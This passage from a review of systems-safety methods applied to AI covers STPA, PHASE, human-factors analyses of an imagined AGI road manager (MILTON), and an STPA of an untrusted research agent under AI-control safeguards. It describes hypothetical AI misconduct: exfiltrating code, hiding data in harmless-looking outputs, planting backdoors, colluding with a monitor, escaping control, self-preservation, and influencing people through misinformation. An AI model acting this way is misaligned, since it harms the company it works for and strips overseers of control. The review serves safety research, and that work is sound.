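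The comparison favours STPA, though partly because of how the researchers set it up. Their FMEA of the data stage covered six filtering steps, none of which involved one team instructing another. An FMEA of the teams' procedures might have caught the delay. The researchers also did the analyses themselves, without an experienced safety engineer, and called a finding new if they hadn't seen it discussed in the literature. They couldn't check whether the predicted problems would occur. STPA worked without any details of the image model, which they count as an advantage. For filters and deadlines it probably is, but it also means that the analysis reveals little about what the model itself might do.

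### PHASE and the problem of changing capabilities

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, then proposed Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), a guideline for other analysts doing STPA on AI. They developed it from three cases and have since revised it. The first case was a linear regression model that a team in the Netherlands was building to warn clinicians of sepsis in premature babies. The second was a program that researchers in Canada were developing, which learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes who use an artificial pancreas. The third was the storyboard case. For the insulin program, Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months, while for the sepsis model she relied mainly on a published paper and one meeting with the developers.

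The losses now included a patient's death or injury and the loss of privacy, comfort, money or the physician's reputation. In the sepsis case, one unsafe control action is an incorrect alarm. In the corresponding loss scenario, the physician doesn't understand why the alarm went off and makes the wrong diagnosis. The model's accuracy might seem acceptable if the model were tested alone, because the danger comes from a physician misreading an imperfect warning.

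The analysts also had trouble drawing the control diagram for this case. Formally, the physician decides and the program advises, but if the hospital requires physicians to use the program, its warnings constrain their decisions and it in effect becomes a controller. PHASE therefore tells analysts to draw these roles according to the circumstances. Outside hospitals too, an ordinary management policy can give an AI control over people without the AI seeking it.

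Rismani and colleagues also report a class of loss scenario that they consider unique to AI, in which safeguards no longer suit a model that has changed through retraining, an update or wider use. "Unique" is probably too strong, since Dobbe's chapter already includes Leveson's lesson that systems drift towards higher risk, and an outdated process model is a familiar cause in STPA. But with AI the controlled process can acquire new abilities, while conventional STPA usually deals with systems whose capabilities are fixed. Carlucci and colleagues later treated the mismatch between safeguards and a model's actual capabilities as a hazard in its own right.

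The storyboard case is relevant to Khlaaf's argument about operational envelopes. A text-to-image platform has an open-ended range of uses, and Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary to determine whether anyone could control a given hazard. They narrowed it to producing and releasing one storyboard, where a person chooses the prompts, a filter screens the pictures and someone decides whether to publish. This made the analysis possible, but its results apply only to storyboards.

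None of the three cases involved an agentic AI, meaning one that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this but expect PHASE to help with such systems by showing where people do and don't have control. The insulin program partly supports that expectation, because it doses the patient without a person approving each decision and adapts as it runs. But it controls little besides the dose. An agent that can write programs, send messages and obtain passwords has far more possible commands, and the case doesn't show whether an analyst could list them usefully.

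Carlucci and colleagues nevertheless include this work among the first applications of STPA to frontier AI, which is generous because the study included a linear regression. Elif Ayvali's essay *Beyond Alignment*, from March 2025, discussed AI development and what developers could learn from safety-critical industries. Barrett and colleagues cite it and the 2025 STPA of a company's research agent as demonstrations that the method applies to systems that include AI. However, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) wrote in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers of products with machine-learning components rarely adopted either FMEA or STPA.

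### The catastrophic losses left out

Neither the Codex framework nor the studies by Rismani and colleagues list mass death, a lasting seizure of power or a permanent inability to stop an AI among their losses. The Codex entry on weapons comes closest, but it concerns malicious people using a model that does what they ask. None of the scenarios involves a model deceiving its overseers, copying itself or resisting shutdown. These omissions partly reflect the systems of the time, since a program that suggests the next few lines of code has little opportunity to escape.

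STPA's reliance on stakeholders to identify losses also partly explains this, because artists discussing their work will mention creativity and reputation before human extinction. If nobody names a catastrophe as a loss, analysts won't look for its causes in the later steps. Koessler and Schuett had raised the subject of catastrophe in 2023, but they were reviewing techniques and didn't carry out an STPA of one.

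## Human-factors analyses of imagined AGI systems

Between 2022 and 2024, a group of human-factors researchers analysed AI systems that might escape human control. Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people work with machines and organisations, and how to make that work safe. Several of the group, including Paul Salmon, Scott McLean and Gemma Read, work at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia. Because AGI did not exist, the researchers imagined two systems run by it: an uncrewed combat aircraft and a manager for the roads of one Australian state. They described each system in enough detail to draw a diagram, then broke one part of the diagram at a time to work out what could go wrong.

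Researchers call this kind of invented setting an "envisioned world". Engineers also use such settings to plan space missions. The technique partly answers Khlaaf's complaint about missing operational envelopes, because whoever invents the system also decides its purpose and where it will operate.

### The combat aircraft and Broken Nodes

Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022), in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, analysed the aircraft with a method called Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes. In a work domain analysis, the analyst describes what a system is for and what it has to work with, but leaves open who does what and in which order. The result is a chart that normally has five levels:

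1. the purposes of the system
2. the values and priorities by which people judge whether it is achieving them
3. the functions it must perform
4. the processes that its equipment makes possible
5. the equipment itself

Lines join each entry, or node, to related nodes on the levels above and below. Readers can follow the lines upwards to see why something is there and downwards to see how the system achieves it. On a road, for example, a camera detects vehicles, detection supports traffic monitoring, and monitoring helps reduce injuries, which is one measure of a safe road system.

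The analyst then takes each node in turn, supposes that the system fails to achieve it, and follows the connecting lines to see what else would be affected. Supposing that a value is not upheld can reveal more than supposing that a camera fails, which has familiar effects. For example, the aircraft might still destroy its targets but no longer limit harm to civilians. An FMEA would miss this failure because all the equipment works.

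Salmon and colleagues concluded that the most critical risks arise when the AGI pursues its goals at the expense of other values, or becomes so intelligent that people can no longer manage it, rather than from poor performance. In *Summoning the demon?*, Read, Salmon and colleagues (2023) applied three methods to the imagined aircraft and reached the same conclusion in almost the same words.

The journal version followed a year later. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, combined Broken Nodes with a second method, Broken Links, and sorted the risks into five categories:

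- **Sub-optimal performance:** the AGI does its job badly.
- **Goal alignment:** it pursues its goals at the expense of other things that people value.
- **Super-intelligence:** it outgrows people's ability to manage it.
- **Over-control:** presumably, people restrict it so tightly that it can't do what they built it for.
- **Enfeeblement:** in the wider literature on AI risk, this means that people lose skills and initiative as machines take over their work.

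According to Salmon and colleagues, the armed forces can manage most of the performance risks through their existing procedures for designing equipment, but conventional safety management has never dealt with goal alignment or super-intelligence risks. The claim that these risks are new is convincing for super-intelligence, because a safety management system assumes that managers understand the equipment well enough to set limits on it and withdraw it from service. The claim is less convincing for goal alignment, because companies have often pursued output at the expense of safety, and officials in the Dutch benefits scandal that Dobbe analysed tried to catch fraud at the expense of families. The new element is that the machine might choose or change the goals by itself.

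Salmon and colleagues propose controls on the developers, inside the AGI, and in the wider system of people, organisations and rules around it. They present these mainly as work still to do. Salmon had already given some examples of controls in the wider system in 2023, including certification, emergency procedures, and training for human and non-human workers.

### The road system and Broken Links

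The second imagined system is the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network, or MILTON. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) sets it in about 2050, to fit forecasts that AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2070. A state government owns MILTON and wants it to make the roads safer, more efficient, less polluting and cheaper to run. MILTON controls self-driving cars, electronic signs, other roadside equipment and surveillance systems, but the cars share the roads with ordinary drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors MILTON.

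The researchers worked out this world in three online workshops. One of their sources was a STAMP control structure of Australia's existing road system, which some of them had drawn for an earlier study. They then applied Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), a method that other analysts have used for air traffic control and submarine control rooms. Six of the eight authors spent two days together drawing three networks:

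- **Tasks:** five broad tasks, such as monitoring the roads and managing public relations, which contain 37 sub-tasks. Fifteen one-way connections join the five tasks.
- **Agents:** 33 people, organisations and technologies, including MILTON, the police, insurers and social media.
- **Information:** 41 items, from traffic status and crash data to MILTON's plans and its "imagination", meaning the courses of action it simulates.

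Four of the authors then combined the networks into tables listing the information that has to pass between each pair of tasks or agents. For the Broken Links step, McLean took each connection in these tables, supposed that a piece of information did not get through, and wrote down the consequence. Salmon reviewed the results, the others commented, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

This produced 141 risks from the connections between tasks and 222 from those between agents, or 363 in all. McLean and colleagues sorted them as follows, often putting one risk in several categories:

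| Category | Risks between tasks | Risks between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 |
| Design | none listed | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 |
| MILTON leaves human control | 11 | 10 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 |
| MILTON preserves itself | 1 | 2 |

Most of these risks are ordinary problems. If MILTON doesn't pass crash data to vehicle manufacturers, for example, they can't use it to design safer cars. Many of the risks would also stop MILTON or the road system from improving. For instance, MILTON can't learn about a new type of crash if nobody reports one.

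McLean and colleagues say the public-relations risks were new to the literature on AGI. If MILTON tells the public too little about how well it is meeting its goals, people may distrust it, and the government might even remove it. McLean and colleagues count this as a risk because they are analysing whether MILTON succeeds. In an analysis of loss of control, the public's power to have MILTON removed is a safeguard, and an STPA analyst would want to know whether it works.

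### From a broken link to a risk

One of the 21 risks of MILTON leaving human control begins with managing the AGI, the only one of the five tasks that humans monitor. This task should supply MILTON's objective functions, which formally state what it must optimise, to the task of operating the AGI. McLean breaks the link between the two tasks, so the objective functions don't arrive. According to McLean, MILTON may then choose its own functions and might remove itself from its operators' control to achieve its own goals.

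The path from a missing objective to an escape is incomplete. A program that receives no objective might do nothing, report an error or continue with the previous one. It will escape only if it can invent goals and will act on them against its operators' wishes, and the diagram establishes neither. McLean and colleagues take these assumptions from earlier writing about AGI, in particular the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent with almost any final goal will also seek resources and try to prevent anyone from switching it off. Readers who accept the thesis will find the risk plausible, but the broken link adds little to the case for it.

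The analysis gives a stronger result for the link through which MILTON should report its plans to its human controllers. If the plans don't reach them, the controllers can't tell whether MILTON intends to do what they programmed it to do, and they may fail to intervene in time. This scenario doesn't require MILTON to want anything. In Thomas's scheme, this is bad feedback, and an engineer could respond to it, perhaps by blocking any plan until the controllers confirm they have received it. McLean and colleagues find similar risks when information about MILTON's behaviour, reasons, awareness or simulations doesn't reach the controllers. They conclude that an AGI must show its controllers what it is aware of and what it is planning.

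The method can miss hazards because it treats a link as broken only when information is missing. If MILTON sends its controllers a false plan, or receives their order to stop and disobeys it, the link still counts as working. McLean and colleagues do consider that MILTON might deliberately withhold unflattering crash figures, and they mention possible dishonesty as a consequence of one broken link. But the procedure doesn't prompt the analyst to check every link for false, late or harmful messages. In STPA, a missing command is only one of the four types of unsafe control action.

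In some of the paper's most alarming scenarios, MILTON makes harmful use of a working connection rather than a broken one. McLean and colleagues calculated how central each agent was to the network and found that personal apps, the police and social media were especially central. They suggest that MILTON, which would probably have no direct connection to cyclists or pedestrians, could influence them through apps and social media. It might also spread misinformation to get human drivers off the roads, lobby governments, or persuade insurers to raise premiums.

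The statistics behind this argument also evidently come from a network with more connections than the one described in the text. McLean and colleagues write that they included only two-way interactions between MILTON and the other 32 agents, which allows at most 64 one-way connections, but they report 546. MILTON would also be the most central agent in such a network, but several others score higher on centrality. This mismatch needn't affect the 222 risks between agents, but it makes the argument about apps and social media harder to assess.

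### How far the findings reflect the inputs

The same eight people wrote all four papers on the aircraft and the road system, so the papers' agreement is not independent confirmation. Six of them had also written a systematic review of the field, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, 2021). The MIT AI Risk Repository's 2024 summary of that review lists 16 articles and six categories of risk, the first of which is an AGI removing itself from human control. Two years after the review, McLean and colleagues used it as a source for MILTON's networks and found that risk again.

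The choice of information items has a similar effect. The 41 items include "AGI awareness", "imagination", "threats to AGI" and "threats from AGI". An analyst who includes awareness and imagination in the diagram will find that MILTON could conceal them. An analyst who imagined MILTON as separate programs for traffic lights, routes and maintenance would have had no such links to break, but would probably still have found the same problems with crash data.

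The risk counts are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an AGI would be, and they don't reflect likelihood or severity. About 6 per cent of the risks concern MILTON leaving human control, but that is a share of table entries, and a team that divided "AGI plans" into short-term and long-term plans would have had more entries. McLean alone did the first round of link-breaking, so the study doesn't show whether another analyst would have found the same risks.

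Of the three conditions for an analysable scenario, MILTON meets the one requiring a bounded system with identifiable controllers and is weakest on evidence. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks, and explain that there are no experts on AGI road management because, to their knowledge, nobody is developing such a system. However, traffic engineers, police officers and insurers could have checked most of the connections, since only the parts about MILTON's inner workings lack experts.

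Because the researchers invented the system, they could also set its boundary where they liked. They did not analyse the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, either from attackers getting in or from MILTON using the access to cause harm. They recommend separate research on these risks because they were studying whether information arrived, not how it travelled. But an outside connection is one of the first things an analyst of loss of control would examine. The researchers also left out interactions between agents other than MILTON, and describe their 363 risks as only a subset.

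### Disagreement among human-factors researchers

In 2023, Salmon, McLean, Read and seven other human-factors researchers each answered three questions about the risks of AGI and what their field could do about them. Nancy Cooke, who studies teamwork between people and AI at Arizona State University, does not think AGI is possible, because people and machines are intelligent in different ways, and she sees no reason to want it. She wrote that if it did arrive, its risks would be no different from those of guns, planes or social media, which people can use for good or evil.

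Cooke prefers narrow AI that does one job reliably, much as handlers train a dog to sniff out drugs or bombs but not both. Gebru and Torres similarly call for well-scoped systems. But Cooke also suggests using AI to monitor and coordinate large numbers of people and narrow programs, which is close to MILTON's job. Such a coordinator could cause harm without thinking like a person, and its controllers would still need to know its plans. Cooke's objection therefore counts against the scenarios in which MILTON invents its own goals, but not those in which its controllers lack feedback.

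Missy Cummings, a professor of robotics at George Mason University, was more worried about people who believed AGI had already arrived. She gave the example of Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat because the car seems able to drive itself. She called ChatGPT "unquestionably" narrow, a description that does not fit today's general-purpose models. Her concern about overtrust, which is a concern about passive loss of control, has held up better.

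Peter Hancock of the University of Central Florida takes nearly the opposite view. He expects an AGI to work against any limits people place on it, and probably to overcome them faster than people could react. He also thinks human-factors research has little influence on an industry driven by profit. If he is right about the AGI, controls inside the system would fail, and controls on developers would have to work before anyone built it.

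Some of the doubts came from people who had worked on the imagined systems. Chris Baber, a co-author of all four papers, argued that alignment cannot solve the problem because it rests on the mistaken assumption that human values can be expressed as quantities to maximise. Read thought that people probably could not monitor a superintelligent system through conventional displays, and that the AGI might design its own. This is a problem for the road study's main recommendation, because if MILTON designs the display that shows its plans, the controllers are relying on MILTON for the evidence they need to check it.

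McLean criticised the methods because most are slow to carry out and give a static picture, whereas an AGI might learn and change quickly. He also questioned whether hierarchical methods such as STAMP would suit future systems that behave more like networks. He may be right about how such systems will behave. But if people are to stay in control of an AGI, someone has to have authority over it, and a STAMP diagram makes it obvious when nobody does. The EAST networks show who exchanges information with whom, but not who can overrule whom.

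The ten researchers nevertheless reported a clear consensus that AGI could pose a significant threat to human health and wellbeing. That is hard to reconcile with Cooke's answer, unless the consensus was only that any powerful technology can do serious harm.

### Work since 2025

Salmon has since argued for the same approach to existing AI. In *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* (UniSC, 2025), he wrote that existing systems had already shown deceit, hacking and attempts to preserve themselves. He argued that safety depends on how people, organisations and technologies interact, and that researchers had done little work on how AI agents interact with one another. The road study also has this gap. Salmon regards regulation as only one part of a network of controls that also includes training, standards and incident reporting.

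In *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026) return to roads and ask the more modest question of how to divide responsibility once an AI system is introduced. They point out that highway engineers might need a new role working with the AI and confirming its schedule, and that new roles could require more coordination with everyone else. An STPA analyst could use this directly because it specifies a controller and a decision the controller must make.

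A preprint on ergonomic principles, *The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint*, is closer to STAMP. It treats AGI alignment as a problem of hierarchical control, based on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher who also influenced Leveson. It reinterprets well-known thought experiments about AI as cases of automation surprise, in which a machine does something its operators didn't expect, and mode error, in which operators act as if the machine were in a different mode.

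Salmon included STPA in his 2023 list of methods for forecasting the risks of AGI, but the systems-theoretic studies of loss of control in 2025 and 2026 came from other groups. Barrett and colleagues wrote theirs partly as practical guidance for safety and risk managers. Carlucci and colleagues studied an existing setting, in which AI agents write code and manage infrastructure inside the company that developed them.

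## An STPA of a research agent inside an AI company

In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a system much closer to existing technology than MILTON. An AI company uses one of its own language models as a research agent to write code and run experiments for the staff. The agent can browse the web and can read and change files that contain trade secrets. Nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Mylius asked how the agent might send the company's code to outsiders, and how the company might fail to stop it.

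Mylius is a chartered engineer who, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Simon Mylius*, spent 13 years integrating safety-critical systems for hydrogen and high-voltage vehicles. He wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He had noticed that the safety frameworks AI companies publish mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts as ways to find hazards, but don't describe a systematic method. In a short talk, *STPA & AI Control* (2025), he said he wanted to address how a company can be very confident that its safety argument covers everything important.

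### The company and its safeguards

Mylius took the scenario from *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, a 2025 paper by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues. In that paper, "AI control" means safeguards that should stop an AI from causing harm even if it is trying to. Leveson uses "control" much more broadly.

He drew the system boundary around the company and listed 14 entities:

| Group | Entities |
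|---|---|
| People | User, human auditor, blue team (maintains the safeguards), red team (designs attacks to test them) |
| AI models | Untrusted agent, untrusted monitor, trusted monitor, trusted editor |
| Routing and checks | Scaffold layer, automated code review, periodic evaluator |
| Places | Local file repository, deployment environment, internet |

A user gives the agent a task through the scaffold layer, the software that passes messages and files between the other entities. The monitors rate how suspicious the agent's solution looks. The scaffold can send a suspicious solution to the human auditor, and the trusted editor can rewrite it. The trusted monitor and trusted editor are copies of a weaker model, which Mylius assumes cannot scheme. The untrusted monitor is another copy of the agent and might collude with it. The periodic evaluator tests the monitors and the auditor, for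 example with simulated attacks, and the blue team can shut down the whole deployment.

The count of 14 slightly overstates the size of the model because the internet is outside the boundary, the red team finishes its work before deployment, and the deployment environment contains several of the other entities.

Mylius lists six losses, all to the company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the capacity to operate. He notes that a full STPA might include other stakeholders' losses, such as damage to national security, but he analyzes only the loss of intellectual property. Loss of control is not one of the six, but the analysis is still relevant to it because Mylius considers the possibility that the agent works against its overseers, which neither the Codex framework nor the studies by Rismani and colleagues did.

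### Hazards that name a component

A threat model supplied 18 hazards, of which Mylius prints four:

- H1: The agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders.
- H2: The agent creates unauthorised communication channels.
- H3: The agent hides sensitive data in outputs that look harmless.
- H4: The agent creates backdoors in code or systems.

He follows H1 through the rest of the analysis. Inverting H1 gives the constraint that the agent must not transmit sensitive data to outsiders.

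Each of the four hazards describes something that one component does, which breaks Leveson and Thomas's rule that a hazard must describe the whole system. H2, H3 and H4 are also largely ways of causing H1, so they would fit better as causes in the later steps. A version that follows the handbook would be "Sensitive data is accessible to outsiders without authorisation".

The difference affects what an analyst will find. If an employee pastes secret code into a public website, the company loses intellectual property, but H1 hasn't occurred, because the agent did nothing. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming components this early makes it easy to overlook less obvious causes. Mylius set out to study theft by the agent, as Korbak and colleagues had, and H1 suits that aim. But a company that wants to protect its code needs the wider hazard.

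Eighteen hazards is also a lot. Leveson and Thomas suggest combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, and Mylius's results show why. He links each of the four unsafe control actions he pursues to the hazards it could cause, so that the company can decide which problems to tackle first. But three of the actions are linked to the same 12 hazards and the fourth is linked to ten, so the links do little to help the company set priorities.

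### The command to shut down the deployment

Mylius numbers his control actions up to at least 24 and prints 15 unsafe forms of four of them. One of the four is the blue team's command to shut down the deployment. It can be unsafe in these ways ("exfiltration" means getting data out of the company without permission):

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Command missing | The blue team does not shut down the deployment when exfiltration occurs |
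| Command given | The blue team shuts down the deployment when no exfiltration has occurred |
| Wrong time or order | The blue team delays the shutdown after an exfiltration attempt |
| Wrong duration | The blue team keeps the deployment shut down too long after it has investigated and taken the necessary action |

A false alarm or an overlong shutdown wastes the company's research time but doesn't expose its secrets. Both belong in the analysis because lost productivity is one of the six losses, but none of the four printed hazards covers them. The entry for wrong duration also omits the more dangerous case, in which the blue team ends a shutdown too soon and restarts the agent before anyone has found out how the data was getting out.

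Mylius pursues the late shutdown. In his loss scenario, the blue team detects an exfiltration attempt but delays because the company is under competitive or economic pressure to finish important research. He gives four causal factors:

- **Conflicting goals:** the company wants rapid research progress, and its security protocol gets in the way.
- **A flawed process model:** the blue team believes that it can safely let the agent finish the task under closer monitoring.
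- **Inadequate authority:** security staff can't enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist it.
- **A miscalculation:** the people deciding underestimate the damage from a theft compared with the cost of a delay.

The agent therefore keeps running, and the attempt succeeds. Mylius adds that this sets a precedent for overriding security whenever the business is in a hurry.

The scenario combines two cases. In the first, the blue team could stop the agent but decides to wait, which in Thomas's scheme is a wrong decision despite correct feedback. In the second, the blue team wants to stop the agent but someone more senior prevents it, so the fault lies between the decision and its execution. Better training might help in the first case but not in the second.

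The second story also depends on research leaders, who are not among the model's 14 entities, so no one in the model can overrule the blue team. Mylius must have drawn on general knowledge of how companies behave. Adding research leaders to the model would have given him more commands to examine, such as an order to keep the agent running, and would have raised the question of who settles a dispute. The answer isn't obvious for real companies either, since Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents don't identify who has the authority to pause or restrict a deployment.

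This chain shows how active and passive loss of control can occur together. The agent is acting against the company, and the people who could stop it don't. The shutdown mechanism works throughout, but the EU's definition of loss of control depends on whether people can reliably shut a model down, so one could argue that a team without the authority to use the mechanism has already lost control.

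### A requirement for the late shutdown

Mylius says that a company should use loss scenarios to develop safety requirements, but he doesn't write one for this chain. The handbook shows how to begin. Leveson and Thomas take an aircraft's brake command that comes too late after touchdown and turn it into a constraint: the controller must brake within a set number of seconds. The same inversion for the blue team gives:

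The blue team must shut down the deployment within T minutes of detecting an exfiltration attempt.

T must be shorter than the time the agent needs to send out a damaging amount of code, and the company would have to measure that time. If the agent needs only a few seconds, no human team can meet the deadline, and software will have to cut the agent's connection before anyone investigates.

A deadline doesn't remove the pressure to miss it, so the company also needs a requirement aimed at the causes:

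The blue team member on duty must be able to shut down the deployment without anyone's approval, and research leaders must not be able to restart it until the investigation is complete.

This gives the blue team the authority it lacked and rules out letting the agent finish its task under closer monitoring. Research and security will still have conflicting goals, but they will argue while the agent is off, when a delay loses research time instead of code. The change will probably also cause more false alarms, the second entry in the table of unsafe shutdowns.

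The company could test both requirements by staging an exfiltration attempt without warning the blue team and timing the response. In Mylius's model, the periodic evaluator tests the monitors, the input filters and the human auditor, but not the blue team. Having the evaluator test the blue team too would provide some of the evidence that critics of catastrophe scenarios ask for, at least for this link.

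### The memory reset that fails

In Mylius's technical example, the scaffold layer resets the agent's memory so that the agent can't carry information from one task to the next. In the loss scenario, the scaffold sends the reset command, but a software bug prevents the reset from finishing. The agent keeps what it has learned and could build up sensitive information over several tasks.

The bug is an ordinary design flaw that the company missed because it hadn't tested the reset thoroughly, and an FMEA might well have found it. The other two causal factors are more typical of STPA. The scaffold's process model is wrong because it registers the memory as empty once it has sent the command, and it gets no feedback to correct this because nothing checks whether the memory is empty. Fixing the bug would solve the immediate problem, but a check after each reset would also catch later bugs in the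 reset. The requirement could be that the scaffold must not give the agent a new task until a separate check has confirmed the reset.

Mylius lists this case under commands that a controller does not provide, although the scaffold does provide the command. Leveson and Thomas leave commands that are sent but not carried out to step four, since no unsafe control action has taken place. The finding still holds, but it takes the place in the table where an analyst would expect the simpler case, in which the scaffold never sends the reset.

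The other two scenarios that Mylius develops involve the agent defeating the company's safeguards.

### Whether other methods would have missed these causes

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. As evidence, he cites causes in his loss scenarios that Korbak and colleagues would have to address to strengthen their safety case. These causes range from a software bug to a conflict between departments, and he considers this breadth one of STPA's advantages.

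The comparison is weak, and Mylius acknowledges the main reasons. Korbak and colleagues offered a sketch that they didn't intend to be exhaustive, so a gap in it doesn't show that their method would have missed the cause. He also accepts that other systematic methods might produce similar results. He didn't try another method on the same scenario, not even the kind of expert workshop that AI companies say they use. He also had the sketch when he began, which gave him the advantage of any second reader. One of its co-authors, Benjamin Hilton, supervised his project, which probably helped Mylius describe the scenario accurately but makes the comparison less independent.

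An expert workshop could plausibly have thought of the late shutdown, since managers overruling people who want to stop is a familiar cause of accidents. It happened the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986. STPA required the analyst to ask why the blue team might act too late, and then to ask similar questions about every other command. This is useful because a workshop may spend its time on whichever threat its members find most interesting. A company could test whether using STPA uncovers more problems by giving the same scenario to an STPA team and a workshop, then having outsiders compare the lists without knowing which was which.

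Mylius goes further and writes that a company can't achieve high assurance without a systematic method. He may be right, but Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak (2024) warn in *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering* that even a systematic analysis doesn't guarantee full coverage. Mylius cites their framework when he explains how to turn STPA results into a safety case.

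### From hazard analysis to safety case

Safety cases are the structured arguments that Khlaaf and West contrasted with AI companies' vague promises. British industries adopted them after disasters such as the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. AI researchers have taken up the idea since 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

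Mylius's procedure has eight steps. The company first claims that the system is safe to deploy in a given context, then divides this into claims that the system will prevent each loss. It supports each of those by arguing that the system prevents the hazards behind the loss, and that particular control actions prevent each hazard. It then lists the ways those control actions could be unsafe, and the loss scenarios that could make them so. Finally, it gives evidence that it has put specific mitigations in place or met specific safety requirements. If the system changes, staff can follow the links between the claims to see which parts of the argument need revising.

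Mylius writes that this procedure can build confidence that the safety case hasn't missed any causes. But it only ensures that the company responds to every cause on the list, and the list may be incomplete. Ahlbrecht and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center addressed this gap in a safety case they built from an STPA of a system that warns pilots about possible collisions. At each level of the argument, they recorded the assumptions behind it, such as that the analysts had found every loss, and what someone had to do to justify them. Their software raises an error if, for instance, the case relies on a peer review that hasn't taken place.

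Mylius's eight steps have no place for such assumptions. Adding them to the late-shutdown chain gives something like this:

| Level | Claim | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The company does not lose its intellectual property | The list of losses is complete |
| Hazard | The agent does not transmit sensitive data to outsiders | The hazards cover every way of losing the data |
| Control action | The blue team can stop the agent by shutting down the deployment | The model includes everyone who can affect the shutdown |
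| Unsafe control action | The blue team does not shut down late | The analyst has found every unsafe form of the command |
| Loss scenario | Competitive pressure does not delay the shutdown | The analyst has found every cause of delay |
| Mitigation | The person on duty has the authority to act and meets the deadline in drills | The drills resemble a real attempt |

Several of these assumptions are false for Mylius's published example. H1 doesn't cover the careless employee, the model leaves out the research leaders, and the table of unsafe shutdowns has no entry for restarting too soon. A reviewer who had to justify each assumption would have had a good chance of noticing these gaps.

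Using STPA to build a safety case is also slightly odd, because Leveson is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises her objections. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. They often write the argument after the design is finished, too late to affect it, and the safety case becomes paperwork. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review called its safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

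STPA partly answers the objection about biased evidence. Hawkins wants the people who build a safety case to look at each stage for reasons why the claim might be false, and STPA's list of unsafe control actions provides such reasons. For example, a company that claims its blue team can stop the agent must explain what happens when the blue team acts too late. The company can still write a complacent answer, so someone independent has to review it.

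The objection about timing applies more strongly to Mylius's example. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for advanced AI mostly justify a decision to deploy a finished model. They write that in aviation, a system is safe to deploy because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. The AI control sketch is part of the literature they criticise. Although Mylius sees an advantage in starting an STPA early, his analysis covers only the deployment phase. It takes the trained agent and the tested safeguards as given, so it can't show whether the company should have trained the agent differently.

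Mylius cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce strong safety cases, because good enough security is hard to achieve and scheming is hard to rule out. Mylius replies that loss scenarios would improve a company's risk assessment even if it deployed the model without a strong safety case. That seems right, and it is a better argument for STPA than the eight steps, because a company could act on the late-shutdown scenario without claiming that the whole system is safe.

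### Cost, subjectivity and expertise

Mylius expects companies to object that STPA is slow and expensive. He replies that they can start with the losses that worry them most, and cites Google's small pilot study as evidence that a modest effort can be worthwhile. He also argues that defects cost more to fix after deployment, and that companies could reuse much of an analysis for other products and threats. After an incident, investigators could start from the same control structure, using a related method that others have applied to the Boeing 737 Max crashes and the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

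The savings have limits. Mylius acknowledges that even an analyst who cares about a single loss needs a detailed model of the control structure and has to check every command in it. He studied only one scenario, so he couldn't show how much of the work would carry over to another, and he recommends further studies partly to find out. He also suggests that language models could do some of the analysis, because STPA breaks it into small, documented tasks. That could save a lot of labour, but a company shouldn't give the job to the model whose trustworthiness is in question.

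Mylius responds to the concern about subjectivity by arguing that expert judgement may be the most appropriate basis for analysis, because data on the risks of advanced AI is sparse and numerical methods can break down for events without precedent. This is a fair reply to someone who wants probabilities, but it doesn't address whether a second analyst would have found the same hazards, and Mylius was the paper's only author.

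He thinks companies can get the expertise they need by hiring specialists or sending staff on courses, and that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks. His own paper suggests that the finer points take longer. Its published hazards still name a component, even though he is an experienced safety engineer and received feedback from Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, among others. An AI company that relied on beginners would need someone to check their work.

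Companies may also say that their existing methods are good enough, but Mylius argues that they can't easily verify this unless those methods are systematic, because nobody can tell what an unstructured discussion left out. He wants them to publish the methods they use and, if they have no structured one, to try STPA. In a trial, one or two people would choose a threat, interview the staff who know the system, compare their findings with the hazards the company had already identified, and record how long the work took. This would provide the comparison that his paper lacks.

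Mylius considers it particularly valuable to analyse a real system with information from its developers. They could say who can overrule the blue team and how quickly the agent could send out a file. An outsider cannot work out either from a published sketch. In his profile for the Future of Life Institute, he describes STPA and safety cases as "largely absent from frontier AI development".

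## A general table of causes for loss of control

In the late-shutdown example, STPA prompted Mylius to ask why the blue team might act too late, but he had to think of commercial pressure himself. In December 2025, Steve Barrett and four colleagues published a table of possible causes to help analysts with this step. They take the simplest control loop that has an AI in it, rather than a particular system, and ask how the characteristics of AI could make each part fail.

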